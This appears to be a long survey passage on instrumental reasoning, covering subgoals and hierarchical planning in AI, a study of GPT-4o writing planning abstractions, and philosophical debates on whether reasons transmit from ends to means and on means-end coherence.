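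Yudkowsky's example of a failure is a person who wants chocolate from the supermarket and so needs to get into the car. Ripping off the door with a steam shovel would achieve that subgoal, but nobody does this, because people notice that the usual reason for getting into the car would no longer apply. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes lets through the details it was meant to hide. In those cases, the agent should discard the subgoal's stored value and calculate the expected utility of the actual plan.

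Using the steam shovel can go wrong in two ways. It may wreck the car so badly that it can't be driven, so the subgoal no longer leads to the end. Or the car may still run, and the driver gets the chocolate along with a repair bill. The agent can catch the first problem by checking the condition about B and C, but it can catch the second only by scoring the plan as a whole, because the repair bill is part of the rest of the outcome.

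In a less destructive case, the woman has $3,050 in savings, and a trip to the shop costs $20 for fuel and $40 for food. Two cars are for sale, one at $3,000 and one at $2,900, and either would satisfy the subgoal "has a car". If she buys the first, she has $50 left, so she can drive to the shop but can't pay for all the food. If she buys the second, she has $150 left, which covers both fuel and food. If the more expensive car is nicer, a planner who considers only the subgoal will choose it and end up short of food.

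The mistake was already in the table of actions, where money is something she either has or lacks and buying a car uses none of it. If she works backwards with amounts, she finds that she needs $40 before buying food, a car and $60 before driving, and the car's price plus $60 before buying the car. That total is $3,060 for one car and $2,960 for the other. The correct subgoal is therefore "has a car and at least $60".

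Pollock discusses the general problem. A subgoal often has several parts, as when someone who wants to light a fire needs both a match and tinder. One action rarely supplies all the parts, so the planner makes a separate plan for each and then merges the plans. But two plans that each work alone may *destructively interfere* with each other. For example, the woman can afford either the $3,000 car or the food and fuel, but not both.

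Sometimes changing the order removes the interference, as with the blocks. Reordering does not help with the money, because the total is $3,060 whichever she pays for first, so she has to change one of the plans. Where plans do not interfere, Pollock recommends leaving the order open. Someone baking bread has to turn on the oven and fetch the flour, and may as well start with whichever is nearer at the time.

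To detect interference, a planner can keep *causal links*, which record what each step is for. One link in the woman's plan would show that she sets aside $60 to pay for fuel and food. Any other step that uses up the $60 threatens the link. Conventional planning programs look for such threats before they propose a merged plan. Pollock argues that an agent in a complicated environment can't always do this, because it may have no procedure guaranteed to determine whether a threat exists. Such an agent should propose the merged plan and be ready to withdraw it if a conflict turns up.

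This seems closer to what people do. If the woman wrote every requirement into her subgoal (a car that runs, that isn't stolen, that fits in her street, and so on), the list would have no obvious end and the subgoal would save her no thinking. Setting a short subgoal and checking the whole plan afterwards takes less effort, provided she checks before she pays.

### Actions that stand for many actions

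So far the subgoals have been states, but *hierarchical planning* also groups actions. "Buy a car" stands for many detailed sequences of actions, each with its own seller, price and paperwork. Planners call these sequences its *refinements*. An abstract plan such as "buy a car, drive, shop, eat" stands for all the ways of filling in the details.

In *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell build on a method they developed in 2007 and 2008. The planner describes an abstract action by the set of states it can reach. With both cars for sale, "buy a car" can leave the woman with a car and $50, or with a car and $150. Her abstract plan works because one of these states leads to a meal and she can choose it. They call this an *angelic semantics* because the agent will make the remaining choice in its own interest. If a dealer picked the car for her, both states would have to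 lead to a meal.

Working out exactly which states the action can reach may take as much effort as listing every refinement, so the planner uses two approximations. The upper one contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. The lower one contains only reachable states, but perhaps not all of them.

If no state in the upper set leads to the goal, no refinement will work. A woman who knows that no car costs less than $3,000 can drop every plan that involves buying one, without reading any advertisements. If some state in the lower set leads to the goal, at least one refinement works. If a friend has promised to sell her a car for $2,950 or less, she will have at least $100 left, so she can commit to buying a car before they agree on a price. When only the upper set contains a state that leads to the goal, she has to look at the details.

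Bounds on cost work in a similar way. If a taxi costs between $100 and $140 and a delivery between $25 and $40, and either would serve her equally well, she can rule out all taxis before phoning any firm. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, state two conditions under which this pruning never discards the best plan. Every detailed plan that belongs to an abstract action must also belong to at least one of that action's refinements, and the bounds must be correct. They tested the approach on problems such as getting a robot to press switches in the right order to open the doors on its way. It found near-optimal plans in problems with 10¹³ states.

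The search is much shorter if the planner can refine each stage separately. According to Wolfe and colleagues, the stages become independent problems once the states between them are fixed. If the first stage must end with the woman at home, a car outside and exactly $150 in her account, somebody else could plan the second stage without knowing how she got there. If the only requirement is that she has a car, the two stages still depend on each other, and the planner must find several solutions to the first stage, one for each state it might leave her in.

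Their example is a robot tidying a room, which has to decide which object to put away next, where to stand, how to grasp the object and how to move its arm. A choice at one level affects the others. Making the decisions from the top down is simple, but the resulting plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their algorithm, DASH-A*, works on the stages separately where it can and keeps track of the bounds. When a simulated robot had to move three objects between tables, DASH-A* typically found the best plan in 8 seconds. An earlier algorithm that used bounds but did not split the problem took 51 seconds, and a planner with no hierarchy took 382. On a navigation task with less structure to exploit, the earlier algorithm was slightly faster.

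"Best" here means best among the plans that the hierarchy allows, just as a maximiser chooses only among the plans she has thought of.

An abstract description in a hierarchy can also imply that a plan will work when no detailed version of it does. Banihashemi and colleagues call an abstract description *sound* if, whenever it implies that a sequence of abstract actions will achieve something, some detailed way of carrying out that sequence achieves it. In their example, a driver must take a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The abstract description covers routes and bars priority shipments from route B. It does not specify whether this shipment has priority, but route C is open to all shipments, so a planner can choose C without finding out. The detailed description covers individual roads, closures and the weather, and replaces "deliver" with unloading the goods and getting a signature.

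By this standard, a description that leaves out the woman's bank balance is acceptable while the $2,900 car is for sale, because she can still refine "buy a car, drive, shop, eat" into a plan that works by choosing that car. Once the car has been sold, the description wrongly implies that the plan will still succeed.

### Asking a language model for the abstraction

In all these methods, somebody first has to decide which details to leave out. Experts usually do this by hand, which is slow and expensive. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, do it instead. They gave the model a detailed planning problem, written as preconditions and effects, and a plain English sentence stating the abstract version's purpose, and asked it to write that version. The examples were new, so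 the model could not have seen them in training.

Human experts scored the changes the model should have made, and the researchers ran each example five times. The table gives the lowest and highest average score in each group of examples. All prompts except those for the first group contained a complete worked example.

| What the model had to do | Examples | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room | 10 | 97–100% |
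| Merge alternatives, such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb | 8 | 87–100% |
| Merge a sequence, such as entering a username and then a password | 11 | 48–100% |
| Merge alternative sequences, such as two ways of holding a workshop | 6 | 44–70% |

The model was better at grouping actions than at grouping the facts that go with them. When merging sequences, it often kept several detailed facts where one abstract fact would have been enough. Still, in most runs it grouped the actions correctly and a planning program found the right abstract plan. The model also sometimes merged too much. For a robot that collects an order from a restaurant and takes it to a customer, it sometimes produced one action, "pick up and deliver", where the researchers wanted two. Describing the two stages more specifically fixed this.

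GPT-4o is much weaker than the models of late 2026, so its low scores are poor evidence about what language models can do now. Banihashemi and colleagues also compared the model's answers with sound abstractions written by an expert, but they did not prove that the model's own abstractions were sound or ask it to spell out how to carry out each abstract action. For the woman, that would mean a plan that begins with "buy a car" but no guarantee that any car on sale would leave her enough money for dinner.

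## Deciding whether a reason for the end is a reason for the means

A planner can work out that buying a car would get the woman to the shop, and expected utility can rank that plan against taking a taxi, but neither shows whether she has a *reason* to buy the car. She clearly has a reason to eat, but philosophers disagree about whether this gives her a reason to buy the car and, if so, how strong a reason.

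A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Other reasons can outweigh it, so someone can have a reason to do something she ought not to do. The woman may have some reason to buy a car for $3,020 even if she ought to order a delivery for $30.

### Having a reason and having consistent attitudes

The man who mistook petrol for gin made a choice that fitted his attitudes, though on some theories he had no reason to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a man who wants above all to be healthy but intends, out of habit, to smoke a cigarette. He believes he must light it first, so an intention to light it would fit his intention to smoke. But if his reasons depend on his strongest desires, it is not true that he ought to light it.

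A person can also have a reason without having the end. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) describes Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, yet she has reason to feed him, and it would be strange to say that she has no reason to buy the food.

Many philosophers also deny that adopting an end creates a reason. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White imagines deciding, for no good reason, to rotate the square tiles in a bathroom by 90 degrees, which means tearing them up, turning them and sticking them down again. If the decision created a reason to take each step, it would create a reason to do the whole job, because the steps add up to the job. People could then create reasons to do worthless things just by deciding to, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*. In most accounts,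 philosophers avoid this by starting from a reason for the end and asking whether it transmits to the means.

### Raz's principle about plans

According to Raz's *facilitative principle*, when a person has a reason for an action and no competing reason defeats it, she has reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would help her perform it. For example, someone with such a reason to be in Oxford has reason to fill the car with petrol and drive there, take the train, or ask a friend for a lift.

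The principle applies to a set of plans much like the sets described earlier, since Raz requires a plan to be feasible and to have a reasonable chance of success. If an 80% chance of success is reasonable, the woman has reason to buy a car and drive, to take a taxi, and to order a delivery, but no reason to do all three. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, take "only one" to mean that there is a reason for each plan, but no reason to carry out more than one that is enough by itself.

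Raz holds that a person has reason to take a single step only if she has adopted and is pursuing the plan it belongs to. So the woman's reason to eat supports the whole plan of buying a car, driving and shopping, but it supports buying the car only if she is following that plan. If she has decided on the taxi, she has no reason to buy a car as well.

Her reason also depends on the circumstances. If Raz has reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, he normally has reason to buy a plane ticket. If a strike grounds all flights, he still has reason to visit her but no reason to buy a ticket, because it would not get him there. If he can see only one of three good films and ought to see A or B rather than C, he has reason to buy a ticket for A and reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy one for C.

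The reason for a plan is also not always as strong as the reason for the end, because plans have advantages and drawbacks of their own. Raz gives no formula relating the two strengths.

### Six simpler principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines the problem using six principles that leave out Raz's qualifications. Three apply to necessary means and three to sufficient means.

| Version | Necessary means | Sufficient means |
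|---|---|---|
| Ought | If you ought to pursue the end, you ought to take every necessary means | If you ought to pursue the end, you ought to take every sufficient means |
| Strong reason | A reason for the end is an equally strong reason for every necessary means | A reason for the end is an equally strong reason for every sufficient means |
| Weak reason | A reason for the end is some reason for every necessary means | A reason for the end is some reason for every sufficient means |

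Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska. He could fly there, but the fare is more than he would earn, and a merchant ship would take him for free. The ought principle for sufficient means implies that he ought to fly, which is wrong. The example doesn't refute the two reason principles for sufficient means, because he could still have a reason to fly that the fare outweighs. The principles for necessary means don't apply to the flight, since he can get there without it.

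John Broome's example is a more serious problem for the reason principles. A man has reason to relieve his hunger. Eating a sandwich would do this, and so would killing himself. Both the strong and the weak principle for sufficient means imply that he has a reason to kill himself, and many people would deny that he has any such reason, even an outweighed one. The principles for necessary means are again unaffected, because he can eat the sandwich and so does not need to kill himself to relieve his hunger.

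The strong and weak principles for necessary means face a problem when the only means is terrible. A college could improve its policy, but only by unanimous agreement, and one old don resists every change. Killing him is therefore necessary for the reform. If there is reason to improve the policy, both principles imply that there is reason to kill him. The ought principle for necessary means avoids this implication, because the need to kill someone is a strong reason against the reform. It is then not true that anyone ought to carry out the reform, so the principle doesn't imply that anyone ought to kill the don.

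Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a counterexample to the ought principle for necessary means. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he must accept the commission to do so. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he would very probably write it. Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept than Dispatch does, and perhaps he ought to decline. The case also counts against the strong principle for necessary means. It does not count against the weak principle, because Procrastinate may still have some reason to accept, or against the principles for sufficient means, because accepting is not enough to produce a review.

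A means can also be sufficient but superfluous. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. If she also gave Drug 2, it would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug that relieves the pain. Giving Drug 2 would help to cause the relief, yet she seems to have no reason to give it. If she had a reason that was merely outweighed by the drug's cost, a low enough price would justify giving it, but no price does. The case counts against the principles for sufficient means but not those for necessary means, because the end cannot be reached without a necessary means.

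### Applying the principles more than once

In Ryan Millsap's example, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is necessary for the display, so by the weak principle for necessary means he has reason to bake one. Baking a giant loaf is sufficient for baking a loaf, so by the weak principle for sufficient means he has reason to bake a giant one. But a giant loaf would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake.

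The same problem arises for the woman who has $3,050 and a choice of two cars. If she needs a car in order to eat, and buying the $3,000 car is enough to get her one, the two principles give her a reason to buy it, even though it would leave her short of money for food.

Neither principle causes this by itself. Something necessary for a necessary means is also necessary for the end, and something sufficient for a sufficient means is also sufficient for the end. A chain can lead to something that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the end only if it mixes necessary and sufficient means. Kenny's giant loaf, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the display.

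Mixing them can produce a reason for anything at all. Suppose the woman has a reason to eat, and take any unrelated action, such as painting the fridge green:

1. She cannot eat without doing at least one of two things, eating or painting the fridge. So "eating or painting the fridge" is necessary for eating, and she has a reason to do it.
2. Painting the fridge is sufficient for "eating or painting the fridge". So she has a reason to paint the fridge.

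The two ought principles, combined in the same way, imply that if she ought to eat, she ought to paint the fridge.

Kiesewetter and Gertken block such chains by letting only *final* reasons transmit, meaning reasons that do not derive from being a means to something else. Kenny's reason to bake a loaf derives from the display, so it cannot transmit to the giant loaf. The woman's reason to eat or paint the fridge, if she has one, derives from her reason to eat, so it cannot transmit either.

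Another way to stop the second argument is to reject its first step. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, distinguishes ways of performing an action from things that merely follow from performing it. When the woman eats, it becomes true that she has eaten or painted the fridge, but only because she has eaten. She did not have to do a further thing, "eating or painting the fridge", to get her dinner. This reply does not help Kenny, because he does have to bake a loaf for the display.

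Neither repair deals with the examples of the hunger and the don, because those examples apply a principle only once and could start from a final reason.

### Reasons that sound absurd

One can defend the weak principles by accepting that the absurd reasons exist and explaining why people deny them. Schroeder claims that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds plainly false. The claim sounds slightly less insane once he gives the reason, which is that the car contains the recommended daily amount of iron. He then adds that this reason is about as poor as reasons can get.

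His explanation is that people mention reasons to help someone decide, so a listener assumes that any reason mentioned carries some weight. This assumption is stronger when the speaker does not say what the reason is. "There is a reason to eat your car" can therefore sound false when it is true but the reason is unimportant. By the same argument, there could be a reason to kill the don, but one so heavily outweighed that nobody would normally mention it.

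Kiesewetter and Gertken object that people often mention heavily outweighed reasons without sounding odd. If a rescuer can save either a thousand valuable paintings or a single one, it is natural to say that she also has a reason to save the single painting. They also imagine a president with a mild headache who could end it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Even if someone first makes clear that by "a reason" he does not mean one with any significant weight, it still seems false that the president has a reason to launch the missile.

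The missile example is the more troublesome of the two for Schroeder, because it removes the assumption that, on his account, misleads the listener. He could answer that a clarification does not make a strong impression disappear at once, and his account predicts only that the oddness will diminish. Kiesewetter and Gertken accept that they have not refuted the weak principle for sufficient means, but they count the need to explain away such judgments as a considerable disadvantage.

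Defenders of that principle could instead describe the original reason more narrowly. Perhaps the president only has a reason to avoid pain in ways that do not harm others. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that every final reason would then need a long clause ruling out ineffective, wasteful and otherwise objectionable means, which they find artificial.

They propose that a reason for an end is a reason to take *some* means to it, rather than a reason to take each one. Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally attractive piles of hay, had a decisive reason to eat a pile but no decisive reason to eat the left one or the right one. By eating either, it would still have done what it had decisive reason to do. They also allow a reason to transmit to the necessary parts of an optimal means, where "optimal" depends on efficiency and the person's other reasons. If the taxi is the best way for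 the woman to eat, she therefore has a reason to phone for one. She has no reason to buy the car, but if she bought it in order to eat, she would still be taking some means to a meal, which she had reason to do.

A possible objection is that poor means seem better than nothing. Someone who could reach a person stranded on an island either by boat or by swimming for several exhausting hours has more reason to swim than to do nothing. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that "more reason" can compare two options by everything that counts for and against each. Swimming is preferable because there is a strong reason against doing nothing, even if there is no separate reason to swim.

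### When the agent will not follow through

The ought principle for necessary means has a different problem. Broome gives an example similar to the one about Procrastinate. A man ought to see his doctor today, and to do so he must take the day off work. But if he takes the day off, he will not go to the doctor. He will sit at home feeling anxious, which is worse in every relevant respect than going to work.

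*Actualists* hold that what a person ought to do can depend on what he will freely do later. On their view, the man ought to take the day off and see the doctor, but since he won't see the doctor, he ought to go to work. *Possibilists* consider only what he will be in a position to do, so they conclude that he ought to take the day off. Only the possibilist answer is compatible with the ought principle for necessary means.

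In *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, Kiesewetter (2018) defends that principle for the "ought" people use to conclude practical deliberation. He had argued in an earlier article that this "ought" obeys *joint satisfiability*, which means that if a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, he can do both. If the actualists are right, the man ought to see the doctor and ought to go to work, but he can't do both. Someone who knew this would have to intend two incompatible actions or fail to intend something he thought he ought to do, so believing the truth would be enough to make him irrational.

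White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that the man is already irrational before he forms any belief about going to work. He ought to go to work only because he cannot bring himself to do what he thinks he should. If he firmly intended to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that he ought to go to work, so rationality never requires him to intend both. White therefore accepts only the weaker principle that if a person ought to do two things, either he can do both, or he ought to do one of them only if he will not do the other.

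This does not excuse the man. He still ought to see the doctor, and he fails to do that when he goes to work instead, but he does not also waste the day.

To explain why going to work seems better than sitting at home, Kiesewetter suggests that the man ought to make sure that, if he will not see the doctor, he does not take the day off. He can satisfy this requirement by seeing the doctor. White points out that, by the same logic, the man ought to make sure that, if he will not see the doctor, he wears a tinfoil hat. Seeing the doctor would satisfy that requirement too. This doesn't show that there is anything good about wearing the hat, so Kiesewetter's requirement cannot explain what is good about going to work.

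Kiesewetter also argues that a reason for an action is an equally strong reason against any alternative that is incompatible with it. White's counterexample is a country doctor with two patients about to give birth, too far apart for her to attend both. The first is at greater risk, but the doctor is tired and has decided to go home to bed. She can't justify neglecting the second patient by saying that the first needed her more. This excuse sounds dishonest, even though it is true. According to White, the first patient's greater need would justify leaving the second only if the doctor left her in order to help the first. Kiesewetter and Gertken maintain that the objections to the principle fail, so the dispute continues, but the principle's defenders need an answer to White's example.

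### Taking the means for the sake of the end

White's *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* develops this idea into a general account. Suppose someone with a free afternoon has good reason to visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north across a river, and good reason to see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south, but has time for only one. Crossing the river is necessary for visiting Gilly, so the weak principle for necessary means implies that he has a reason to cross it. But if he is going to the exhibition, crossing the river would be pointless.

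According to Niko Kolodny, a reason for an end is also a reason for any action that might help bring it about, and the strength of the reason for the action depends on both the strength of the reason for the end and the probability that the action would help. A man who intends to see the exhibition is unlikely to visit Gilly even if he crosses the river, so he has little reason to cross. The same principle would also explain why Procrastinate has less reason than Dispatch to accept the review.

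White objects that this allows bootstrapping again. Suppose Gilly is ill, which gives the man more reason to visit her than to see the paintings. If he decides on the exhibition anyway, he makes it likely that walking south will lead to the exhibition and unlikely that walking north will lead to a visit. He can then have more reason to walk south than north just because he chose the worse end.

White solves this by changing what the reason is a reason *for*. The man has a reason to walk-north-in-order-to-visit-Gilly, and he has it whatever he intends to do. If he walked north for some other purpose, he would not be doing what he had reason to do. Similarly, an employee with a nine o'clock meeting has a reason to arrive shortly before nine. That also gets her there before noon, but arriving at eleven would not satisfy the reason.

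The account also covers means that are not necessary. If a course of action is sufficient for a worthwhile end, a person has a reason to take each step in it, provided she takes the step as part of that course and in order to reach the end. White excludes superfluous steps. Someone who has reason to give a toast at his brother's wedding has no reason to give the toast and then do the Worm, even though doing both would include giving the toast.

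On this view, the woman's reason to eat gives her a reason to buy the car in order to drive to the shop and eat, but not to buy it and leave it outside the house. The rule about superfluous steps deals with Drug 2. Kenny has no reason to bake the giant loaf, because baking it is not part of any course of action that would complete the display. For the hunger and the don, White relies on the principles being defeasible, so that moral objections to a means may cancel the reason for it instead of outweighing it. This gives the intuitive answer, but it does not explain when an objection cancels a reason and when it only outweighs one.

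White also discusses an objection based on a case of Judith Jarvis Thomson's. A dying patient in great pain wants a lethal dose of a drug, the only thing that can relieve him. His doctor would give it out of revenge for an old slight. It seems absurd that her motive should settle whether she has reason to give the drug. White answers that, whatever her motive, she has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain. If she gave it for revenge, she would not be doing what she had reason to do. That answer is consistent, but it means that the question of whether there is a reason to give the drug has no simple yes-or-no answer.

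### Raz's scepticism and his critics

Raz concludes that there is no distinctive instrumental kind of reason or rationality. His facilitative reasons do not depend on what ends people have, as Annabel's case shows. They are ordinary reasons plus a fact about what helps bring something about, and people weigh them against other reasons in the usual way.

He does think that something has gone wrong with a person who has an end and ignores the means to it. But he thinks the fault lies in how she functions as an agent, and he argues that the same fault can affect her choice of ends. A teacher who believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but does not, shows weakness of will. So does a teacher who does care, and believes his students need detailed comments on their essays, but fails to write them. Both fall short of the same standard, although only the second neglects a means to his end.

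Schroeder uses Raz's facilitative principle against him. If there is any reason to function properly as an agent, then a person who has an end has a reason either to take the necessary means or to give up the end. Taking the means is one way of doing this, so by Raz's principle she has a reason to take them. Even a worthless end would then give her a reason. Schroeder thinks this may be correct. Someone who aims to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn may have a reason to start counting, but one so weak that it sounds false to mention it.

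This defence relies on the same explanation as the reason to eat a car, so the missile example is a problem for it too. But to resist Schroeder's argument, Raz would have to deny that there is any reason to function properly. That is hard to believe, since he calls functioning properly an ideal.

Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, questions whether Raz's examples show that the mistake people make in means-end reasoning also occurs outside it. People who dither over which ends to adopt may be frustrating an end they already have, such as not wasting time. Even if the same mistake occurs elsewhere, that would not show that instrumental rationality is a myth. Philosophers could broaden the concept to cover every failure to follow one's own advice, which Sobel thinks would be a smaller change than abandoning it. On the broader concept, a woman who believes she ought to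 make regular meals one of her ends, but never does, makes the same kind of mistake as one who is set on having dinner but never picks up the phone.

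## Dealing with an end whose means one refuses

Suppose no taxi or delivery is available, the woman cannot walk to the shop, and the only car for sale nearby will go to someone else unless she decides at once. She intends to eat tonight and believes that she will eat only if she now intends to buy the car, yet she does not intend to buy it. These attitudes are incoherent, whether or not she has a good reason to eat.

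Raz gives a similar example. A woman has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong with her even if the car is not worth buying. Philosophers say that she lacks *means-end coherence* and largely agree that this is a fault, but they disagree about what kind of fault it is and whether she ought to correct it.

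### Stating the incoherence exactly

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is incoherent at a time t if three things are true:

- at t, she intends to achieve an end E
- at t, she believes that she will achieve E only if, at t, she intends to take a means M
- at t, she does not intend to take M

A stricter version counts her as incoherent only if she refuses to intend M.

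Looser wording would make the criticism apply to people who have done nothing wrong. If a taxi were available, the woman could intend to eat, believe that buying the car would be enough, and still refuse to buy it because she intends to take the taxi. M must therefore be a means she thinks is necessary.

Whether a means counts as necessary depends on what a person takes for granted. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, considers a lecturer who believes he can reach his eleven o'clock class only if he sets off in his car by 10:30. A helicopter could land at 10:50 and carry him to his office, but nothing he believes gives him reason to expect one. He could also steal his neighbour's car, but he doesn't treat that as an option because he thinks it wrong. Given these assumptions, driving his own car is necessary.

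A person can also believe that a means is necessary without being certain of it. Suppose someone believes that stealing a car is the only way to arrive on time, but sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle, so he cycles. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) discusses cases in which a person who doesn't intend a means he believes necessary need not be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the cyclist may aim to arrive on time without, strictly speaking, intending to.

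The person must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary for the end. A dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she will remove the tooth without that intention. But she will remove it only if she intends to use her instruments, so it would be incoherent of her not to intend to use them. Similarly, Wallace's lecturer knows that he must crush some of the acorns covering the road to reach his class, but it would be odd to say that rationality requires him to intend to crush them.

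Finally, the intention must be necessary *now*. A new doctoral student intends to earn her degree and knows that one day she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She doesn't need to intend it yet if she trusts herself to form the intention when the time comes. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero describes someone who intends to swim in a race tomorrow and must register online. If registration stays open for days, he can rely on himself to decide later, but he can't once it is about to close. Brunero also allows people a short time to adjust their attitudes, since nobody does this instantly. Raz points out that, with all these restrictions, incoherence may be quite rare.

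### Requiring the means or forbidding the combination

The woman can become coherent in three ways. She can form the intention to buy the car, give up the intention to eat tonight, or stop believing that she needs the car, perhaps because a neighbour turns up with a van. Philosophers have stated the requirement she breaks in two ways:

- *Narrow scope*: if a person intends E and believes that she will achieve E only if she intends M, then rationality requires her to intend M.
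- *Wide scope*: rationality requires that, if a person intends E and believes that she will achieve E only if she intends M, she intends M.

The sentences look almost the same, but "requires" applies only to the last part of the narrow version and to the whole of the wide one. Under the narrow version, the woman's end and belief together create a requirement to intend to buy the car. The wide version forbids a combination of attitudes, which she may break up in any of the three ways.

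The narrow-scope version faces a bootstrapping problem. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope version, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend to kill his rival simply because he intends to stay in power. The wide-scope version, which John Broome and Wallace defend, avoids this conclusion because the ruler can comply by giving up the intention to stay in power.

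Wallace compares this with logic. Someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, need not conclude that he ought to believe q, because his belief in p may be the one to abandon. The comparison also helps with ends that people pursue against their better judgment. Late at night, a man decides to buy a bottle of rum, though he thinks he shouldn't, and cleverly tracks down the only shop in town that is still open. It doesn't follow that he ought to go there. But if he were set on having the rum and did not go, he would make a further mistake by violating the wide-scope requirement.

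### When only one way out is open

The bootstrapping conclusion doesn't follow for the ruler because he can change his mind, but Kieran Setiya describes a smoker who can't. The smoker intends to smoke and believes that he must buy cigarettes to do so, but he doesn't intend to buy any. He is psychologically unable to give up the intention to smoke or the belief, so he can become coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If he ought to be coherent, and if people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do, then he ought to intend to buy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* applies the same argument to a ruler who can't stop wanting power.

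A defender of the wide-scope version could reject the principle about necessary means, and the case of Professor Procrastinate gives some independent reason to doubt it. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposes instead that people have a reason to be coherent only because they have a reason to govern themselves. A smoker who can't revise his end can't govern himself in this matter, so he has no reason to be coherent, and therefore none that could transmit to the cigarettes. Bratman accepts that the smoker is still irrational, so on this view someone can be irrational without having any reason to change.

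Brunero objects that a person may govern himself even when he can't change his end. *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning* (Lee, 2025) describes his example, in which someone wants a smoker to smoke and is ready to interfere if the smoker ever decides against it. The smoker never does, so nobody interferes. He still seems to be governing himself, although he could not have changed his end.

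Lee gives another reply on behalf of the view that people always ought to be coherent. If smoking would kill the smoker, it is false that he ought to smoke, so he need not accept that he ought to buy cigarettes. This is true, but Setiya's argument started from the claim that the smoker ought to be coherent and never assumed that he ought to smoke. Lee also says that it may be more reasonable for the smoker to stay incoherent than to start smoking. That sounds right, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that he always ought to be coherent.

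Raz's objection to the wide-scope version doesn't depend on unalterable ends. He argues that a reason to do one of two things is a reason to do each of them, since doing either satisfies it. So if the ruler has a reason either to give up his end or to kill his rival, he has some reason to kill his rival. But the same principle gives Broome's hungry man a reason to kill himself. Anyone who accepts that this reason is real but hugely outweighed can say the same of the ruler's reason to kill his rival. Anyone who denies that the hungry man has such a reason has grounds for rejecting Raz's principle. Either way, the objection gives little reason to reject the wide-scope version in particular.

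Another objection is that the wide-scope version treats all three ways out as equally good. Suppose the woman stops believing that she needs the car just because the belief is inconvenient. She is now coherent, but dropping the belief seems less rational than buying the car or going without dinner. A natural reply is that she breaks a different requirement, to base her beliefs on evidence. Giving up dinner can also look more like escaping the wide-scope requirement than complying with it. This matters less if her original fault was the combination of attitudes, since she no longer has it.

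### One of the attitudes is already a mistake

Neither version explains why incoherence is a fault. A good explanation should show what an incoherent person always gets wrong and what she gets right by becoming coherent, even if she does so in a bad way.

Niko Kolodny and Kiesewetter deny that coherence is a separate requirement. In their view, an incoherent person always has some attitude, or pattern of attitudes, that is wrong for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the madman who is set on nuclear war but, in this version, doesn't intend to launch the missile he thinks he must intend to launch. He ought not to intend to start a war, whether or not he is coherent.

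The difficulty comes with harmless ends. Suppose a shopper ought to take one of two equally good cans of beans. He intends to take the left one and correctly believes that to do so he must intend to stretch out his left arm, but he does not intend to stretch it out. He is permitted to intend to take the left can and permitted not to, so neither having that intention nor lacking the intention to stretch out his arm seems to be a mistake by itself. One reply is that deciding on the left can gives him a small extra reason that breaks the tie. But critics, including Broome and Brunero, deny that intentions create reasons this way.

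A more promising reply is that intending to eat without intending to buy the car is never the woman's best option. As long as she does not intend to buy the car, and knows that she doesn't, her evidence shows that she will not eat. Intending to eat is then pointless, and there is always some reason against having a pointless intention. It might, for example, stop her from making other plans for the evening. She would therefore do better to give up the intention to eat than to keep it without intending to buy the car. This leaves open whether she should go without dinner, since buying the car might be better still. The argument depends on her knowing what she does and does not intend, which people sometimes get wrong.

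It also leaves out what she gets right if she becomes coherent in a bad way. Suppose she ought to buy the car and eat, but gives up dinner instead. She seems to have put something right, though she still lacks the intention she ought to have. Defenders could say that she has done something necessary for what she ought to do, namely "buying the car or giving up dinner". In the same sense, someone who ought to post a letter but burns it has done something necessary for posting it, namely "posting or burning it". But "buying the car or staying incoherent" is also necessary for buying the car, so by this standard she would have put something right even if she hadn't changed at all.

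Kolodny also suggests that when people notice they are incoherent, they ought to work out which attitude to change. On his view, once they have decided, being told to be coherent feels binding because it reminds them of what they already think they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of an employee who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. She has gone against both her own judgment and her reasons, yet she has still corrected some fault, since her plan is now coherent.

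### Coherence as something one ought to have

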